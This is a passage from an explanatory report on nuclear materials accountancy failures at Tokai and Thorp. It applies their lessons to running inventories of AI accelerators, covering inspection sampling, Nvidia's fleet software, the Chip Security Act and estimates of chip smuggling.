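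More measurements of the same kind would not necessarily have helped, because Lyman attributes part of the uncertainty to biases, and a bias common to all the gloveboxes doesn't cancel. If each glovebox instead had its own independent error of 15 percent, the errors would partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total would be only about 3.9 kg, which would have been small enough to exclude a loss of 8 kg.

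The IAEA therefore asked PNC to cut open the gloveboxes, remove the powder and send it for chemical analysis, which is far more accurate. PNC refused. Cost may have been one reason, since a Japanese official said replacing a single glovebox would cost tens of millions of dollars. The Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group that campaigned against proliferation, made the discrepancy public in May 1994 and called the plutonium "unaccounted for". Japanese officials replied that they knew where it was, and that IAEA inspectors had verified the amount during a routine monthly inspection in April.

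The two claims can both be true, because PNC knew where most of the powder was but did not know the amount to within 8 kg. An inspector could measure the gloveboxes every month and confirm where most of the powder was without determining the amount that precisely.

After the publicity, PNC agreed to shut the plant down, recover the powder and install new equipment that would retain less powder and could be measured more accurately. The work cost $100 million. In November 1996 PNC announced that MUF was below 10 kg, so the clean-out had accounted for at least 59 kg. The remainder could still have been slightly more than a significant quantity, but it was small enough that ordinary measurement error could plausibly explain it.

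The failures here were in measurement and response. A MUF of 69 kg was obvious without a statistical test, and the operator had known for six years that powder was building up. Monthly balances would have shown the MUF growing, but they could not have shown whether the powder was still in the gloveboxes or had been stolen.

NRTA could have been used to trigger an earlier clean-out. With an uncertainty of 15 percent (one standard deviation), inspectors can rule out a loss of 8 kg as long as the hold-up is below about 32 kg. Requiring the operator to clean out before that point would have kept the discrepancy within what the instruments could resolve. Better instruments would have helped more. An uncertainty of 6 percent, the figure for glovebox detectors of the kind now at Rokkasho, would have been just enough to rule out a loss of 8 kg from a hold-up of 69 kg.

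### The missing 206 kilograms at the Tokai reprocessing plant

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it began operating. The Japan Times reported that the government ruled out illicit removal. The figure was a shipper-receiver difference, not a MUF. It was the gap between the plutonium that reactor operators calculated they had shipped in spent fuel and the plutonium Tokai measured in its input tank.

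A reactor operator can't measure the plutonium in a fuel assembly directly, so it calculates the amount from the fuel's history in the reactor. Some difference between the calculated amount and the amount measured at the reprocessing plant is therefore normal. But at Tokai the difference grew by an average of about 8 kg (one significant quantity) a year from 1977 to September 2002, and reached nearly 3 percent of all the plutonium the plant had processed.

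The government had known about the problem for years. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 that inspectors would take random samples of the highly radioactive liquid waste. In 1998 the agency told the Japanese authorities that its results differed from the operator's declarations. While the plant was shut from 1997 to 2000, the IAEA, the state and the operator worked on better ways to prepare and analyse the samples. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said in January 2003 that the agency "remains confident in its conclusion that no nuclear material has been diverted".

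On 1 April 2003, Japan's science ministry reduced the difference to 59 kg. Its report explains where the other 147 kg went:

| Explanation | Plutonium | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Washed into the liquid waste without passing through the input tank | 106 kg | Improved analysis of the waste, and a new estimate for waste already turned into glass |
| Decayed before reaching the input tank | 29 kg | An assessment of decay before 1994, which the accounts had ignored |
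| Stuck to the empty hulls | 12 kg | Measurements with a neutron monitor developed with Los Alamos |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg | What remains |
| **Total** | **206 kg** | |

The largest item came from the filter that cleaned the dissolved fuel before it reached the input tank. When staff rinsed the filter, the water carried undissolved residue and plutonium to the waste tanks by a separate route. The ministry found 94 kg of plutonium in the tanks and another 17 kg in waste already sent to be made into glass, about 110 kg in total. Only 4 kg of this had passed through the input tank first. The other 106 kg had been on the site all along but had never been counted in the measured input.

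Plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. If that isotope makes up a tenth of the plutonium in a shipment, the total amount of plutonium falls by about half a percent for each year the fuel waits in a pond. Decay could therefore plausibly explain a loss of 29 kg from about 7 tonnes.

Lyman doubted that anyone could know these figures so precisely, because it is hard to measure plutonium in hulls and high-level waste and to establish the fuel's original mix of isotopes. The ministry's report partly answers this objection by naming a method for each item, but it gives no error for any of them. The IAEA's current targets for measuring liquid waste would imply a standard deviation of about 9 kg on the 106 kg, which is more than a significant quantity for that item alone. The ministry's explanation is convincing about where most of the plutonium went, but much less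 convincing as a calculation accurate to the kilogram.

The final 59 kg was about 0.9 percent of the plutonium processed, which the ministry considered reasonable given the errors in the measurements and in the reactor calculations. The IAEA confirmed the revised figure. Such errors could easily explain a difference of that size, but they could also hide the diversion of seven significant quantities. The accounts alone therefore could not show that nobody had diverted plutonium. To support that conclusion, the ministry cited inspections, cameras and seals, checks of the plant's design, and visits to look for undeclared activities.

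The measurement failed at Tokai because plutonium could bypass the input tank, where accounting for the solution began. NRTA, which inspectors had used there since about 1990, could not correct this, because a balance that starts at the input tank omits any plutonium that never reaches the tank, however often the operator closes the balance.

Accurate measurements of the waste might have exposed the problem earlier. If the waste tanks count as part of the process area, the 106 kg would have appeared there as plutonium with no recorded entry, making MUF negative. A test for losses alone would not flag a negative MUF, but at a plant with an unmeasured route, a negative MUF should be investigated just as a positive one would be.

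Japan took almost five years after the IAEA's 1998 findings to correct the accounts, and the ministry admitted that it should have acted faster. It promised to respond more quickly to any future discrepancy and said it would apply the experience at Rokkasho.

### The leak at Thorp

The discrepancy at Thorp, in Britain, had a simpler physical cause. The plant measured its dissolved fuel in two 23-cubic-metre accountancy tanks, which hung inside a sealed cell from weighing devices above its ceiling. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006) describes how a pipe feeding one of the tanks broke.

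Jets driven by compressed air mixed the solution before sampling and made the hanging tank sway. Engineers had removed the blocks that limited this movement because they feared the blocks would pass dangerous loads to the cell walls in an earthquake. Their calculations showed that a full tank could safely be mixed for three hours, but the operating instructions did not emphasize this limit. From 1996, operators mixed the tanks for longer, and also when they were only partly full, to see whether this would make the plutonium and uranium measurements more accurate. The repeated movement eventually cracked the pipe, so these changes in mixing contributed to the largest discrepancy in the accounts.

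The leak began before 28 August 2004, possibly in July, and probably became much worse on 15 January 2005. When a camera showed the floor of the cell on 20 April, about 83 cubic metres of solution had collected there. None of it had left the building, and the operator recovered it by mid-June.

Sources give two figures for the plutonium. The British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, put the loss at 22 tonnes of uranium and around 160 kg of plutonium, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. Lyman gave 190 kg in 2005, before the regulator published its report, along with an early estimate of 19 tonnes of uranium. His plutonium figure may have been a rule-of-thumb estimate, since it is exactly 1 percent of 19 tonnes and spent fuel typically contains about 1 percent plutonium. The regulator's figure, which is equal to 20 significant quantities,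 is the better one to use.

#### Eight months of signals

As at Tokai, the accountancy signal was a shipper-receiver difference. Thorp processed fuel in campaigns, usually for one customer at a time, and calculated the difference after each. It normally stayed within 0.45 percent either way. Nuclear Engineering International, reporting the findings of the operator's board of inquiry, gives this sequence:

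| Date | Signal | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | 0.59% for the campaign of 14 July to 3 August | Treated the excess as insignificant |
| 17 March 2005 | 3% for the campaign of 9 September to 29 January | Had it checked independently, then blamed the complex calculation and carried on |
| 22 March | An unusual result again for the July campaign, but normal first figures for the February one | Decided that the problem was a calculation error in one campaign, and speeded up the final balances |
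| 13 April | 3.9% for the July campaign | Waited for the remaining result |
| 14 April | 9% for the campaign of 31 January to 25 February | Alerted managers and looked up the samples from the cell's sumps |
| 18 April | A balance showing that about 19 tonnes of uranium had gone | Stopped the plant the next day |

The account does not explain why the figure for July rose from 0.59 to 3.9 percent. Greenpeace International's *Leak of Radioactive Liquor in the Feed Clarification Cell at BNG THORP* (2005), a review by consulting engineers, instead treats 3, 3.9 and 9 percent as the results of successive checks of the autumn campaign. On either reading, staff had a confirmed difference of more than six times the normal limit on 17 March.

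They also had evidence from the sump under the tanks, which should have contained only a little clean acid. A sample taken on 28 August 2004 had 50 grams of uranium per litre. A computer link was down, so the laboratory faxed the result, and nobody entered it into the system until after the leak was discovered. Samples from the neighbouring sump showed 9 grams per litre in November and about 60 in February, and nobody acted on those either. Other sampling attempts brought up no liquid.

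The sump's level gauge should have given the quickest warning. But Livens and Bodel report in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that it had been in a "low" alarm 85 percent of the time since 2000, and staff had got used to the alarm. The gauge was still reading normal when the camera revealed the leak.

#### Why staff did not believe the figures

The accountancy staff had some reason to suspect an error in the arithmetic. The calculation was complicated, and the first figures for the February campaign looked normal, even though a real leak should have affected that campaign too.

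The belief that Thorp could not leak was harder to justify. Staff called it a new plant, although it had been running for 11 years. Everyone the board interviewed had thought a loss this large had to be a paperwork mistake. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) adds that staff expected the sump alarm to warn them of any major leak. So the accountants' figures seemed implausible partly because an alarm that didn't work had not gone off. An earlier leak in another Thorp cell had gone unnoticed for years until it was discovered in 1998. An internal inquiry then made 28 recommendations, mostly about sumps and their instruments, but the company kept no formal record of how far it carried them out.

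Poor communication helped delay the camera inspection. Operations managers did not know that the safeguards staff were worried until the high results arrived in April. Someone then requested a camera inspection for the weekend of 16 and 17 April, with priority over production. The managers had not heard the reason and thought it unreasonable to give the shift team all the work, so they postponed the inspection until Monday. It began on Tuesday.

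#### The claim of operational NRTA

The operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), had been promoting NRTA for years. Jones, in *Near Real Time Materials Accountancy at BNFL*, called it "vastly superior to conventional accountancy", with a much higher chance of detecting sudden losses. In 2001, BNFL and Euratom officials told an IAEA symposium that NRTA was "fully operational" at Thorp. But according to the company's review of the leak in 2005, its accountancy system was meant to provide overall balances and was not designed to be "responsive to track material on a more real time basis". The review recommended introducing a system that could do this. Lyman, who quotes both statements, concludes that the earlier one was a bluff.

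Another possible explanation is that NRTA was working well for the rest of the plant while the leak continued. The solution leaked before the plant had weighed it, and NRTA's opening figures would have included only the solution that reached the accountancy tanks. Foulkes, in *Production and Verification of Materials Measurement Data for Near Real Time Accountancy*, wrote that BNFL adopted NRTA because Thorp would have so much plutonium in process. Most of the process lies downstream of those tanks.

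This would make the 2001 claim true of part of the plant, but still misleading, because anyone who heard that NRTA was fully operational at Thorp would have assumed that it could detect the loss of 20 significant quantities. Euratom's part in the claim is also awkward, because Euratom was responsible for detecting a diversion of plutonium within a month. It had the operator's accounting data and, apparently, its own access to process data, but Lyman finds no sign that it noticed the leak before the operator did.

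#### What earlier balances would have changed

The measurements at Thorp were good enough to give a clear test result, a difference of 3 percent against a limit of 0.45 percent, but the response failed. The accounts were useful, since they led to the inspection after the gauge and the samples had not, but they were slow. A loss on the first day of the autumn campaign would not have appeared in a result until 189 days later, because the campaign lasted 142 days and the calculation took another 47.

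Comparing shipped and received material every ten days would have shortened this delay considerably. The normal limit would have been wider for so short a period, but a difference of 9 percent would probably still have stood out. Thorp could have had its warning in February instead of mid-March if the laboratory and the accountants had worked faster than they did for a campaign. The small leak of 2004 would have been much harder to detect.

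Solution monitoring might have detected the loss even sooner. The plant's computer already recorded how much solution left the tank after the centrifuges and how much reached the accountancy tanks. Burrows and colleagues report that these records showed growing discrepancies, but that operators did not routinely look at them. A 9 percent loss from a full batch of 23 cubic metres is about 2,000 litres. Even gauges with an error of 1 percent would have shown a loss of that size at the first transfer.

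None of this would have helped if staff had explained away the warning. By 17 March an independent check had confirmed a large discrepancy, but staff spent the next four weeks on further calculations while the plant kept running. Starting with the paperwork was reasonable because it took little effort. But a camera inspection took only a day or two once it began, and taking a fresh sample from the sump would also have been easy. Physical checks should start on the day of the alarm, alongside the recalculation. If theft had caused the discrepancy, the 34 days from the confirmed result to the discovery on camera would have exceeded the one-month timeliness goal.

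## Setting up a running balance for AI accelerators

In a large data center, as in a reprocessing plant, valuable stock keeps arriving, moving around and leaving, and stopping work to count it would be too expensive. Accelerators are much easier to account for, because a data center has nothing like a plutonium plant's tanks, columns and gloveboxes. Each accelerator is a separate object with its own serial number, so staff can count it as they would a fuel assembly or a sealed canister.

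In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) proposes checking compliance with a treaty on AI development by tracking the chips used for it, and argues that inspectors could adapt nuclear materials accounting to do this. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be below, or close to, what states already accept for nuclear safeguards, provided the treaty covers only the most compute-intensive work in data centers.

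The following table extends the comparison to the terms of NRTA:

| Term | Reprocessing plant | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Material balance area | Part of the process between two good measuring points | A site with few gates |
| Inputs | Dissolved fuel | Deliveries |
| Outputs | Product and waste | Returns, resale and scrap |
| In-process inventory | Solution and powder in the equipment | Accelerators in racks |
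| Hold-up | Plutonium stuck in pipes and gloveboxes | Units in repair, in crates or on trolleys |
| MUF | Kilograms missing from the balance | Serial numbers missing from the list |
| σMUF | Tens of kilograms a year at a large plant | Zero for an honest count |
| Significant quantity | 8 kg of plutonium | None agreed |
| Timeliness goal | One month | None agreed |
| Solution monitoring | Levels and densities in tanks | Reports that accelerators send over the network |

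(The pairings are an interpretation and do not come from Baker's paper.)

### Where to draw the boundary

The operator could draw the balance for a single hall, for the whole site or for the whole company:

| Area | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | A discrepancy is quick to locate | Staff have to record every swap with other halls, the spares store and the repair workshop |
| Site | Transfers pass through a few guarded gates | A missing unit could be anywhere on the site |
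| Company | Moves between the company's own sites don't affect the balance | Some units are always on the road, where nobody can count them |

The site is probably the best place to start, because it already has a fence and only a few loading docks. The operator can still keep a separate list for each hall to narrow down a search. In a rented data center, one company may own the building, another the accelerators, and a third may use them. The company that controls the gates is the natural choice to keep the account, since it can record every transfer.

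The inputs are new deliveries, units from other sites, and replacements that the manufacturer sends for faulty units. A replacement usually has a different serial number, so staff have to cancel the old entry and create a new one. The outputs are returns to the manufacturer, sales, transfers to other sites, and scrap. Scrap needs the most care because somebody could record a working unit as scrap and remove it without leaving a gap in the balance, so a second person should confirm that the unit was destroyed. The contents are the accelerators in racks, the spares, the repair stock, and anything still in a crate or waiting for disposal.

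The operator also has to decide what counts as one item. A server holds several accelerators, and staff often move it as a whole. Scanning one label per server would be quick, but a server with an accelerator missing would still scan as complete. The account therefore needs the serial numbers of each accelerator and the server that contains it.

### How many units matter, and how soon

The significant quantity for plutonium is based on how much is needed to make a bomb, but for accelerators it would depend on the purpose of the account. An owner worried about theft would want to know about every missing unit. So would a government enforcing export controls, because the rules apply to each unit that crosses a border.

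A treaty that limits the training of large models could use a higher number, the number of accelerators somebody would need to break the limit. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to verify rules on large training runs, and calculated how many of Nvidia's H100 accelerators several past and hypothetical runs would need:

| Training run | H100s needed to finish in a year | H100s needed to finish in 30 days |
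|---|---|---|
| PaLM, a Google language model from 2022 | 82 | 990 |
| Chinchilla-280B, hypothetical | 314 | 3,800 |
| Chinchilla-1T, hypothetical | 4,030 | 49,000 |

(The last column is arithmetic on Shavit's figures.)

On these figures, 1,000 missing H100s could repeat PaLM's training in a month, and 100 could do it in about ten months. Shavit assumes that every accelerator always works at full speed, so a real run would need more. A limit aimed at the largest models of 2026 would allow far more missing accelerators than one based on PaLM, but faster chips would reduce the number. A significant quantity for accelerators would therefore need regular revision, whereas the physics behind the 8 kg of plutonium doesn't change.

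Small losses at many sites can also add up. With a threshold of 1,000 units per site, ten sites could lose 100 each, or 1,000 in total, without any of them reaching it. Shavit points out that several owners could each contribute a small share of their chips to one forbidden run, and suggests that an international inspectorate treat all owners as a single owner.

The timeliness goal for plutonium depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. A stolen accelerator works as soon as somebody plugs it in, but a large training run takes weeks or months. An inspectorate concerned only with such runs could probably accept a monthly balance. An inspectorate trying to stop smuggling would want to detect missing units within days, before they leave the country and while the camera recordings still exist.

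Frequent balances also take much less work here than at Rokkasho, because the operator can read the serial numbers of racked accelerators over the network. The operator could check those accelerators against the list every day. People still have to scan the ones in the storerooms and the workshop, perhaps once a week.

### One missing unit

If staff count honestly and carefully, σMUF is zero, so the operator needs no alarm threshold. Somebody has to explain even a single missing accelerator.

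This removes most of the difficulties that make plutonium accounts so insensitive. A loss is no harder to detect at a bigger site, because the count has no percentage error that grows with throughput. A yearly count would reveal a missing unit just as surely as a weekly one, only later. A thief gains nothing by working slowly, because stealing one accelerator a week leaves 52 missing serial numbers at the end of the year, and the operator can trace each of them separately. The operator doesn't need cumulative sums or Page's test to detect these losses.

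People counting accelerators do sometimes scan a server twice, misread a label or forget to record a swap. Someone can correct these mistakes by going to the rack and looking, which was never possible with the powder in Tokai's gloveboxes. Serial numbers also solve part of the cut-off problem. If staff move a unit between two halls during the inventory and scan it in both, the same number appears twice and the error is obvious.

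### A site with 200,000 accelerators

Suppose a site has 200,000 accelerators on its account, and staff remove 5 percent of them a year because of faults. (The 5 percent is an assumption.) That is 10,000 removals a year, or about 27 a day. If each repair takes 30 days, the number of units away from the racks for repair at any time is:

**10,000 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 820**

With a removal rate of 10 percent and a repair time of 90 days, the number of units in repair at any time would be about 4,900. In this example, the site also keeps about 2,000 spares and repairs units in its own on-site workshop. If a contractor repaired them off site, the 820 units in repair would count as outputs when they left and inputs when they came back, and the contractor's receipts would replace the operator's own scan.

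Here is the balance for one month, with invented figures:

| | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Opening list | 200,000 |
| Delivered | + 2,400 |
| Returned to the manufacturer | − 150 |
| Sold or moved to another site | − 1,900 |
| Scrapped | − 350 |
| **Should be on site** | **200,000** |
| Found in racks | 197,160 |
| Found among the spares | 2,015 |
| Found in repair | 822 |
| **Found in total** | **199,997** |

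By number alone, three accelerators are missing. Comparing the two lists by serial number reveals more. Eleven units on the books did not turn up, and eight units turned up that were not on the books. Staff then look for the reasons:

| Reason | Missing from the site | Missing from the books |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer sent replacements, and a clerk kept the old numbers | 6 | 6 |
| A delivery arrived just before the cut-off time, and nobody had entered it yet | 0 | 2 |
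| Units were on a trolley on the way to the workshop | 3 | 0 |
| No explanation yet | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **11** | **8** |

Two of the 200,000 accelerators remain unaccounted for. The same fraction of Rokkasho's yearly plutonium at full capacity would be 64 grams, hundreds of times smaller than the measurement error of a yearly balance there. The two serial numbers also stay on the list of missing units until somebody finds the accelerators or learns what happened to them, whereas an unexplained MUF is only a quantity, which a later measurement error can cancel.

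The repair stock is the easiest place to hide a theft. A technician could take a working accelerator home and record it as faulty. Nobody expects it back in a rack for 30 days, so a daily check of the racks would not reveal the theft during that time.

The operator could watch for an unusual number of repairs. If faults occur independently, the number of units in repair has a mean of 820 and a standard deviation of about 29, the square root of 820. The operator would therefore notice a hundred false repairs but not twenty. Page's test on the weekly removals would do somewhat better. About 192 units a week would normally come out of the racks, with a standard deviation of 14. If the test were tuned to detect 14 extra removals a week, with a false alarm only once in about 18 years, it would take about ten weeks to raise an alarm, and by then 140 accelerators would be gone. Real faults also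 come in groups, for example when a cooling system fails, and this grouping would make the test less sensitive.

Checking serial numbers works much better. If the workshop has to confirm each unit's arrival within a day, even the first theft disguised as a repair will show up as a unit that left its rack and never reached the workshop, so the thief would need an accomplice there.

### How many units inspectors have to look at

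A balance without measurement error is also easy to falsify. An operator that has secretly sold 1,000 accelerators can leave their serial numbers on the list, and the balance will close exactly. Outside inspectors therefore have to check that the listed units are still there, but they can't inspect all 200,000.

If they check n randomly chosen entries out of N, each false entry has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping. The chance that all d false entries escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the chance of failure that the inspectors will accept, gives the number of checks they need:

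**n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))**

For the illustrative site, with β at 5 percent, the results are:

| False entries among 200,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 600 |
| 100 | 5,900 |
| 10 | 51,800 |
| 1 | 190,000 |

(Arithmetic, rounded.)

The choice of significant quantity therefore largely determines how long inspection takes. If each check took ten minutes, 600 checks would take 100 hours, and 5,900 would take one inspector about six months. An inspectorate that wanted to find a single false entry would have to check almost everything.

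Inspectors can spread the work over time if they accept a later warning. A fresh sample of 600 every month would have a 26 percent chance of including at least one of 100 false entries. Over twelve months the chance rises to 97 percent, if the false entries stay on the list. Rokkasho's planners made a similar choice when they divided a month's sampling into three smaller inventories.

Inspectors are more likely to miss false entries if they sample whole servers instead of individual accelerators. Suppose the operator sold the 1,000 accelerators as 125 complete servers of eight. To save time, the inspectors open 75 random servers and check all eight accelerators in each. This completes their 600 checks, but the chance of finding a false entry is only 31 percent because the false entries are all in a few servers. For a 95 percent chance, they would need to open about 590 servers.

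Honest mistakes also complicate the result. If one entry in 1,000 contains such a mistake, the list has 200 wrong entries, and a sample of 600 has a 45 percent chance of including at least one. Inspectors can't treat every wrong entry as proof of diversion, so they have to follow each one up. Careless record-keeping therefore makes smuggling somewhat harder to detect, much as poor measurement does for diversion at a plutonium plant.

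Reliable reports from the racks would reduce the number of checks most. If inspectors could trust the identity that each accelerator in a rack reports, an operator could place false entries only among the 2,820 or so units in repair and storage. Inspectors would then need about 84 checks, instead of 5,900, to find at least one of 100 false entries. This reduction depends largely on whether somebody could forge the reports, and inspectors would still need to check some racks to find out.

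### Inspections and registries on paper

Shavit's proposal also relies on random inspections, but their purpose is to find at least one accelerator that took part in a forbidden training run. Each accelerator would occasionally store a trace of the model in its memory, which inspectors could check. Shavit's formula has an extra term for the chance that an accelerator stored no trace during the period. If every accelerator were certain to have one, the sample sizes would be almost the same as those from the formula above. For an owner with 100,000 accelerators, Shavit calculates that it would take about 2,980 inspections a year to catch a run the size of PaLM, and 60 to catch one the size of Chinchilla-1T.

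Inspectors would first check the serial number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip so that inspectors can read it both electronically and by eye. A match shows that this is the unit they asked for and that the owner has not secretly resold it. They would then read the stored traces and look for signs of tampering. An owner who doesn't want inspectors in its data center could remove any sensitive storage and send the chosen units to a neutral site. Shavit's paper cites financial audits and the missile inspections under the START treaties as precedents, and describes Baker's work on nuclear arms control as closely related.

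Both schemes assume that inspectors know which accelerators an owner has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a registry in which owners or data center operators would register their chips and where they are located with a central regulator. Every sale would require an update with the new owner and location. The registry would provide an independent record of the inputs and outputs in a site's balance. The manufacturer's list of units shipped to the site should match the site's list of units received, number by number, whereas the shipper's and receiver's figures for plutonium at Tokai ended up 206 kg apart.

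Shavit considers tracking ownership practical because the most advanced chips come from only a few companies. However, a registry started now would miss many of the chips already sold, and Shavit noted in 2023 that governments might not even be able to locate some of them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) covers much more than counting. Its six layers of verification include mechanisms on the chip, equipment outside it, and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. It also considers "compute accounting" with analog sensors, which would presumably track how much computing a site does, something a list of serial numbers can't show.

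All of these are still proposals. Only Baker's 2023 paper sets out to adapt nuclear material accounting itself.

### Nvidia's fleet software

The closest thing to a running inventory in use is a commercial product that Nvidia designed mainly for maintenance. In late 2025, Nvidia announced optional software to help data center operators monitor the health of their accelerators. The company released it in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, free of charge. As Nvidia describes it, the system works as follows:

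1. The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server.
2. The agent sends data on temperature, power, errors and use to Nvidia's service in near real time. It can't change anything on the server, and its source code is public.
3. The service shows the operator an inventory of the whole fleet, divided by location.
4. Once a day, or on request, each accelerator produces a signed report of its configuration. Nvidia's service checks the signature and compares the report with the expected values. This procedure is called attestation.

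The fourth step matters most for accountancy because a copied serial number alone would not pass it. Only Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support attestation. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, appears in the inventory without attestation.

The agent runs on working servers, so it presumably can't report spares on a shelf or accelerators on a repair bench. At the illustrative site, Fleet Intelligence could cover about 197,000 units every day but would miss the 2,820 that are easiest to steal. The operator would still need to scan the storerooms and the workshop.

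On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the software. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The software covered more than 100,000 accelerators at the time, about half as many as the illustrative site has. Nvidia also said it would continue to check at customers' sites that products are where they should be.

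Nvidia's description from May doesn't explain how the service would detect that a server had moved. The service groups servers by the location under which the operator enrolled them. That is enough for maintenance, but an auditor would need independent evidence of the location.

Customers may have a good reason to cooperate. Earlier in November, the Commerce Department had introduced rules requiring a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with customers in Malaysia. He called the new measures "another hurdle", but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped get shipments approved.

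### The Chip Security Act

American law may soon require something similar for exported accelerators. The *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025), which a Republican congressman proposed in May 2025, would require every advanced chip to have a means of location verification before export, starting within 180 days of the law's passage. A House committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*.

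By June, the bill allowed several other methods. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, lists these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination,
- periodic statements by an American or otherwise reliable company that all the chips are "accounted for", if the company keeps secure control of their operation, repair and disposal,
- location checks in which a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server, and
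- other methods that the Commerce Department accepts.

The first two would be item accounting. The conditions on repair and disposal also cover the places where the illustrative site is most exposed. The department could keep a registry of exported chips, recording each chip's location and current user. It could also require companies to report when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time to investigate. But the text does not specify how often companies must take an inventory or how many units anyone must inspect.

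The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him as recalling the reaction "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Its announcement two and a half weeks later makes his account more believable, at least for customers who cooperate, but is little evidence about customers who try to deceive the software. The dispute concerns signals from chips, which an inventory by serial number doesn't need.

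The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill already included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final version, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. They said the text had changed very little. Both houses still had to pass the defense bill, which they have done every year for half a century.

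If the final law keeps the deadlines of the June text and takes effect around the end of 2026, the Commerce Department will have to propose its rules by about the end of September 2027 and finalize them by the end of that year. The June text excludes chips in the United States, so if the site with 200,000 accelerators were in Texas, the law would not require anyone to count them.

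## What a running accelerator balance would miss

The illustrative site could account for all but two of its 200,000 accelerators. That figure covers only the units on the site's list, and it depends on each serial number belonging to a real accelerator. The list also doesn't show what the accelerators compute. Even an owner with nothing to hide might object to letting outsiders see the list.

### Chips that never reach the list

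A running balance of the accelerators in data centers would miss those that smugglers buy through a company that appears legitimate and send abroad before any data center has listed them. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a California company that builds servers, with doing this. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

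One of the three, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the third man is at large. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Houston case in which a warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a nonexistent brand. In Taiwan, prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China.

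Three groups have estimated the total, with 90 percent ranges in brackets:

| Estimate | Period | Accelerators smuggled to China | The same in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

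The figures come from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Its median estimate is about a third of China's total computing power for AI. The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the 2024 figure in the first row and Epoch AI borrowed part of the same model. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

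A balance at each declared data center would detect almost none of these chips. The best fix is to start the account at the factory, using the chip makers' sales records as the opening entry for each chip. Any chip that no declared site later confirms would count as missing.

A similar calculation already exists for one company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators by November 2025, according to the reporting that Epoch AI relies on, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving a MUF of about 50,000. Epoch AI puts the missing units at about 111,000 H100 equivalents, which on Shavit's figures could complete the hypothetical Chinchilla-1T training run in about two weeks. Megaspeed says it complies with the rules, according to Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*, and Epoch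 AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the chips went to China. Much like a large MUF at a plutonium plant, the gap shows whom to question but does not prove diversion.

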